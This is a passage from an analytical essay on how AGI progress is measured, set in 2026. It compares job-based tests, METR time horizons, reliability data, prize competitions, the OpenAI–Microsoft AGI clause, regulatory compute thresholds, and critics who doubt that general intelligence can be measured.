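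In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a further test of those two models and four others. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index, met the standard for an Epoch employee.

The test may understate progress, because Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try. Epoch now partly automates this task in its daily work. If the task had been kept as a sixth category and scored 100%, an average of 65% on the other five would have risen to 71%. Removing tasks that AI has mastered also keeps scores low in the ARC series.

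### Why the measures disagree

By late 2026, the best models had a time horizon of more than a day, completed two-fifths of a set of freelance projects and failed to meet the standard for any job at Epoch. These results differ partly because the tasks differ. METR's software tasks have clear goals and answers that a computer can check, and reinforcement learning works best on problems like that. A freelance project comes with a client's brief, but an employee often has to work out what the problem is, which colleagues to ask and whether the result makes sense.

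Reliability matters at least as much. A 50% horizon counts a task length as reached when a model succeeds half the time, but an employer may need nearly every part of a task to be right. A model could therefore improve for a long time without passing any task and then pass many within months, as can happen on tests that give credit for an answer only if every token is right. This may partly explain why the Remote Labor Index rose so quickly. According to a reader's comment under the post by Hong and colleagues, 36% of failures in the index's first round were incomplete or malformed files, which a better harness can sometimes fix.

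Some of the best evidence on reliability comes from inside the AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's for the same models. For the leading models on September 1, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's models could reliably do only about 12 minutes of real work.

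The gap looks smaller at 50% success. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. The 50% horizon on that work would therefore be roughly two or three hours, about a tenth of the 27 hours METR found. If both OpenAI figures describe similar work, success falls slowly as tasks get longer, with k close to 0.5, and the models fail fairly often even at short tasks. The agents succeeded on 79% of training-run checks but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

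Naam's larger ratios also depend on the extrapolation, which gives almost 27 hours at 80% success, whereas METR's maximum in November was 27 hours at 50%. This suggests that ECI scores don't convert reliably into hours, and that METR's measurements are closer to the companies' data than the ratios imply.

Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of them were, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. In the earlier example with a four-hour horizon and k = 1, that alone would cut the 80% horizon from one hour to 15 minutes. Comparing the models with employees would help, because employees fail at impossible tasks too. The data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and from Google, and Naam acknowledges that Anthropic, which has released less, might be ahead.

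Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be about tasks and reliability, and researchers could investigate both. Epoch could time its staff on their own tasks and calculate a time horizon for those tasks. METR could repeat some of its tasks with vague instructions and human graders. If the horizon fell from 27 hours to three, that would show how much of the difference came from clear goals and automatic checking.

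People who agree on a system's scores can still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they define the term differently. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the researcher Ethan Mollick, who calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI", meaning that its abilities are very uneven. OpenAI's definition requires AGI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and someone who uses it might reply that a system that can't replace one employee at a small research group doesn't qualify.

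### Hawkins's case for robust work

In *Improving AGI Evaluation*, Hawkins (2025) would put more weight on tests like Epoch's. He argues that AI researchers have repeatedly invented tasks from their intuitions about intelligence, with poor results. Machines learned to play chess and hold a conversation without becoming able to do a whole human job. He suspects that they may also learn to solve abstract puzzles like those in ARC without gaining that ability. He instead proposes "robust task execution", which uses data scientists' methods for checking whether a system is reliable enough for a business such as a bank.

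He proposes three kinds of test:

- **Out of time.** Developers train a system only on material from before a certain date and ask it to produce research that people published later. Hawkins's example is the white paper that introduced Bitcoin, which combined earlier ideas and needed no laboratory.
- **Across groups.** Developers remove a subject from the training text in one language, and the system has to write a textbook on that subject in that language.
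- **Under uncertainty.** The system processes documents using a job manual in which some rules occasionally conflict. It has to notice the conflict, then ask for more information or refer the case to a manager.

Each test comes in versions that require different amounts of agency. In an easy version of the office test, the system is told that rules 7 and 42 may conflict and what to do about it. In the hardest, it is told only to follow the manual. Having both versions is useful because a model may handle a problem well only after someone has pointed it out. In its pilot experiment at Epoch, Astra didn't notice that its own settings had caused the missing answers, which is a good example of the failure the uncertainty test is meant to catch.

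The out-of-time test would be a strong safeguard against memorisation, but retraining a leading model without any text from after 2008 would be very expensive. Testers could instead use research that appeared after a model's training ended, but they would need new examples for every model and experts to judge whether a different solution was as good as the original. The office with conflicting rules is more like paid work than a coloured grid is, but it is still an invented task, and someone still has to show that success in it predicts success in a real office.

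Hawkins's tests also don't produce a common scale. They could show that one system works reliably with less guidance than another, but ranking agency as low, medium or high doesn't measure how far apart the levels are. A ranking may still be enough for an employer deciding what to delegate.

### A robot that learns slowly

Imagine a robot that starts with very little knowledge and spends ten years learning by handling objects and talking to people. After three years it can cook, tidy a stranger's flat and learn simple repairs by watching someone, but it can't program. It would do well on the coffee test but badly on every scale in use.

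The robot would fail all of METR's software tasks, so its horizon would be shorter than the shortest of them. It would score 0% on the Remote Labor Index. Its ECI score would be hard to estimate, because the logistic curve approaches zero without reaching it, so a model that scores exactly zero on every benchmark fits best with a capability of minus infinity. Epoch AI's Bayesian method would keep the estimate finite, but the result would mostly reflect the method's assumptions. Hawkins's tests wouldn't help much either, since he deliberately leaves out physical tasks.

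Human time could still be a useful unit for the robot. Researchers could time people on household tasks, from making a sandwich to redecorating a room, and fit a separate curve:

| System | Software horizon | Household horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without a body | 27 hours | None |
| Robot after three years | None | 3 hours |

Neither system is ahead on both, so this is another partial order. Adding the hours together wouldn't settle which is ahead, because an hour of cooking and an hour of programming may require very different amounts of ability from a machine. Fithian's conversion from human time to difficulty applies to the models and software tasks in METR's data, and a robot would need a separate conversion.

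Slow learning wouldn't necessarily count against the robot. METR ignores the years its human experts spent in training and the trillions of tokens used to train a model, so a robot that took ten years to learn programming would get the same horizon as one that learned it in a day. The unfairness comes from testing the robot in year three, while it is still learning, and annual tests would partly correct for this. If its household horizon doubled every year, its developers would have good evidence of progress even while its software horizon stayed at zero, although they couldn't tell from the trend alone whether it would ever learn to program.

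## Who relies on a measure of AGI progress, and who rejects the idea?

An organisation awarding a prize has to decide which system is ahead, even if a researcher could accept that neither the household robot nor the language model is. Companies and governments also have to make this judgement when payments or legal duties depend on how advanced a system is. Each picks a measure that suits its purpose, and that measure often favours some designs over others.

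| Arrangement | Who decides | What counts | Architecture assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize 2026 | ARC Prize Inc. | Puzzles solved, or moves compared with people's | Any that runs offline on limited hardware |
| DeepMind's Kaggle competition | The hosts, DeepMind and Kaggle | The quality of new tests | Language models, in practice |
| OpenAI–Microsoft agreement, 2023 | OpenAI | Ability to earn about $100 billion for early investors | Any |
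| OpenAI–Microsoft agreement, October 2025 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | A definition the companies didn't publish | Any |
| Legal compute thresholds | Legislators | Operations used in training | Large trained models |
| Pachocki's proposed limits | AI companies, by agreement | Partly training loss | Models that predict text |

### Prizes for systems and prizes for tests

The ARC Prize Foundation offered $2 million in 2026 and openly wants to influence research. Its goals include getting more people to explore new ideas and speeding up the discovery of AGI. The rules give the organisers sole discretion over awards and require entrants to publish their code. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* sets a target of 85% on private puzzles, with limited computing power.

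The computing limits affect which designs can win, even though the rules don't mention architecture. Entries run without internet access, so nobody can enter a system that calls GPT or Claude. Frieder took an open language model with 176 billion parameters, removed parts of it and compressed much of the rest to three bits per parameter to make it fit. The compressed model scored 87% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 36%, according to Faisal. Frieder's system started with about 2,300 times as many parameters and the benefit of the open model's training, so the small model might rank higher under Chollet's own definition of intelligence. The foundation's separate prize for papers partly makes up for this, since a good idea can win it without a top score.

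The prize attracts effort. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports 1,455 teams and 90 papers in the 2025 contest. In 2026 there were 8,466 teams across two contests, and 708 papers.

In March 2026 DeepMind and the data science platform Kaggle offered $200,000 in a competition to build new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the abilities where Burnell and colleagues thought existing tests had the largest gaps. There were two $10,000 awards for each ability and four $25,000 grand prizes. Entrants had a month to build their tests, which they tried on a selection of leading models. As a result, the competition produced tests that suit language models, although DeepMind's framework is meant for any kind of system.

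zxsimon's *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes Turn Bench, a prize-winning entry that tests executive functions with simple games. In one set, the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them automatically, and the target changes partway through. A Claude Haiku model spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then decided to finish the farm. Five people who tried the games found them trivial.

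zxsimon doubts that Turn Bench shows much about how models will perform at real work. A good test, in this view, should either closely match the intended use or give stable results when the prompt and context change, and Turn Bench does neither. A month was probably enough time to design a clever test but not to find out whether its scores predict anything. The judges could therefore reward good design, but they had little evidence of validity to go on. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* repeats a complaint that one grand prize went to AI-generated work, but this is unconfirmed.

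In November DeepMind launched a second competition, on reliability. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, describes a benchmark of 544 prompts that checks whether models answer simple questions correctly every time. This standard is much stricter than an average score, because even rare errors add up over repeated attempts. A further $50,000 is available for people who find tasks that the leading models still fail.

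### The AGI clause

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, so the two companies needed to know when AGI had arrived. OpenAI's charter defined AGI by economically valuable work, but a contract requires a more concrete definition.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording over the years. According to documents reported by The Information in December 2024, the companies' 2023 agreement said that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

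Profit has almost no construct validity as a measure of general intelligence, although it has a true zero and accountants know how to count it. A narrow program that discovered one very successful drug might qualify, while an AGI that its owners used only for charity might never earn anything. The contract referred to the *ability* to generate profits, so someone would also have had to forecast them. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. The threshold makes more sense as protection for investors, who would keep their rights until OpenAI could afford to pay them.

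In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft (2025) explained what was at stake:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's cloud service would have exclusive rights to offer OpenAI's models to developers until AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until verification or through 2030, whichever came first.

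OpenAI would have gained from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft would have lost, so it made sense to give the decision to an outside panel. But the announcement didn't specify the panel's members or what evidence they would use. Experts who disagree about how to define AGI would probably also have disagreed about whether it had been achieved.

The panel may never have had any work. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement again, and Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies, which seems right.

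Microsoft and OpenAI had a strong incentive to find a workable measure of AGI, but they settled on calendar dates and a spending cap instead. This suggests that a measure was hard to agree on, though the companies also had ordinary commercial reasons for a new deal. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, points out that OpenAI already had arrangements with Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

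### Rules tied to capability

A regulator can avoid defining AGI by using a substitute, such as the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumed that a general-purpose model posed systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A California law passed in 2025 set the threshold at 10^26. Such thresholds are useful in law because developers can estimate the number of operations before training starts. But the 10^26 threshold would not cover most of the Claude models released in 2026. For language models, Pachocki's proposed limits on training loss would track ability more closely than limits on computation, although Kaplan prefers tests of the finished model.

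Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that AGI policies could apply differently depending on how the term is defined. Wang called it "simply impossible" to write a regulation that fits every definition of AGI. A legislature could still choose one definition for a particular law, as it does with many disputed words.

It is less clear whether that would be a good basis for a law. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, point out that the best standard for measuring progress may not be the best one for assessing risk. If a new model were much better at breaking into computer systems but no better at anything else, its AGI score might not change, though it would be considerably more dangerous. A limit based on that ability would catch the change without anyone having to decide how close the model was to AGI.

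### Is there a single property to measure?

The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that different problems need different abilities, and that some of these abilities are in tension. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but that same flexibility makes them poor long-term planners. She expects similar limits in machines. If she is right, it makes little sense to ask how far a system has come toward general intelligence, because improving one ability can weaken another.

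Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Health is another example. Doctors can measure blood pressure, but deciding which readings count as healthy also requires a view of what is good for people. Judging a system's intelligence likewise depends on which abilities people value.

A general factor in the scores wouldn't settle the question. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that factor analysis can show that a common cause is possible, but other causal structures could produce the same correlations. Kearns found, for example, that much of the apparent general factor in one set of language models came from their size.

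Even so, the correlations count against a strong version of Gopnik's view. If getting better at one ability usually made a system worse at others, language models' scores on different tests wouldn't rise together as much as they do. The correlations are weaker evidence about abilities the tests leave out, such as learning over months.

Test designers can also reply that they don't need a single property. Meredith Ringel Morris, who led DeepMind's paper on levels of AGI, defends the levels as a practical, empirical definition. Gopnik's objection only slightly weakens the case for a profile of separate scores like the one Burnell and colleagues propose, because examiners can measure each ability even if the abilities have no common source. The objection is a much bigger problem for a claim that a system is 57% of the way to AGI.

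### Do current tests miss the property?

Someone can believe in general intelligence and still think nobody has measured it. Scientific American quotes Mitchell's view that exams designed for people don't distinguish a model that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly. This objection is compatible with Wang's theory or Deutsch's, but not with Gopnik's view that general intelligence doesn't exist, because then even a better test would have nothing to measure.

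If researchers check a new intelligence test only against older ones, they may never find out whether any of them measures something useful. The psychologist Edwin Boring described this danger in 1923, when he wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. Researchers could avoid it by comparing scores with performance at real work, and the Epoch Automation Reports are a start.

A test can also miss an ability that a model has. zxsimon suggests that a score depends on both the model's capability and how well the prompt brings it out. For example, a model that can win 90% of games but plays at full strength in only half of them, and loses the other half, will score 45%, the same as a weaker model that always plays at full strength. The designer of Turn Bench would like to test models with many different prompts and report the range of results, which would help to distinguish the two models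 but would require many more games.

### Does measuring AGI harm research?

Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology who was working in AI when the term "AGI" became popular, remembers it as a pejorative. She thinks it divided researchers into people doing meaningful work and everyone else. Many of the supposedly narrow projects, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped advance AI in general. A funder in 2005 who supported only projects that scored well on a measure of generality could have missed those projects.

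Blili-Hamelin and colleagues worry about what definitions of AGI leave out. OpenAI's definition doesn't count unpaid work, such as looking after an elderly parent. DeepMind's levels exclude physical tasks, although these are no harder to specify than mental ones. Legg and Hutter's measure covers achieving goals but not working out which goals are worth having. Most tests also assess systems working alone, whereas people solve many of their hardest problems in groups.

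Mitchell's history suggests that such choices can depend on what the technology can do. She says definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks once it was clear that robots would keep having trouble handling objects. The definitions shifted toward what a person can do at a computer, where machines were improving. A measure based on the newer definition makes language models look much closer to AGI than a measure based on the older one would.

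A measure can become hard to replace once people organise their work around it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite research on university rankings and grades of grain, where a standard came to shape the things it was supposed to measure. In a 2025 position paper, Blili-Hamelin and a larger group argued that the field should stop treating AGI as its "north-star goal". They thought the term created an illusion of agreement. They recommended more specific and more varied goals, and said more people should have a say in choosing them.

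The people who build these measures usually present them as provisional. Adams and colleagues called their requirements a convenient point of departure, and the DeepMind group was willing to revise its definition. Critics accept that a measure can reflect values, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to state those values openly and let the people whom AI affects help choose them. Goertzel's formula, with its explicit weights for goals and environments, would partly meet the first demand, but publishing it wouldn't give those people a say in the values.

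The growth of the ARC Prize is good evidence that a measure can redirect research, but nobody knows what those thousands of teams would otherwise have done, so it doesn't show that the new direction is worse. Some would have worked on AI anyway, and winners must publish their code, which makes the results useful to people who don't care about AGI. The objection that measures steer research in a worse direction is stronger when one measure dominates, because a field that followed only training loss would have little reason to fund household robots.

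### Claims that AGI has arrived

Several people have said that AGI is already here, or nearly so. They have used different criteria.

| Claim | Criterion |
|---|---|
| DeepMind's levels (2023): ChatGPT and similar models are "Emerging AGI" | At least as good as an unskilled person at a wide range of nonphysical tasks |
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig (2023): language models have achieved the most important parts of AGI | Following instructions across many topics, tasks, languages and kinds of input |
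| Economist Tyler Cowen (2025): o3 is AGI | Whether, after asking it many questions, people would have expected an AGI to be much smarter |
| OpenAI (September 2026): "the AGI era" is here | The company's charter requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work |
| Ethan Mollick (2026): Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI | Broad ability with large gaps |

Most of these claims are compatible. A model can be better than an unskilled person at many computer tasks and still fall short of the criterion in OpenAI's charter. That criterion is the most demanding in the table, and results from Epoch and the Remote Labor Index suggest that no public model met it in November 2026.

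Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim depends on which abilities matter most for AGI. They admitted that 2023 models were weak at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that the pair didn't explain why these abilities mattered less than translation or writing code. Models have since improved at mathematics, so the arithmetic example is out of date, but the objection still applies to any ability that today's models lack.

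Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, responded to claims like Cowen's in a 2025 essay, "AGI is not a milestone". They contrasted AGI with the first nuclear bomb, whose success was immediately obvious and changed what countries could do. They expected no similarly abrupt change when a model crosses some threshold of ability, because businesses and governments take a long time to adopt new technology. So other businesses and policymakers would learn little about what to do next from a company's announcement that it had built AGI.

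Their argument is mainly about declaring that AGI has arrived, and it leaves room for measures of partial progress. If adoption depends on whether a system can do a certain job reliably, a test of that job is useful whether or not anyone calls the system AGI. The argument may underestimate how fast things can change if AI speeds up AI research, since an AI company can adopt its own models much faster than a hospital can. For a few years, the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft was an exception to their point, because declaring AGI could have changed who received billions of dollars. The companies had apparently removed that consequence by the time OpenAI announced the AGI era.
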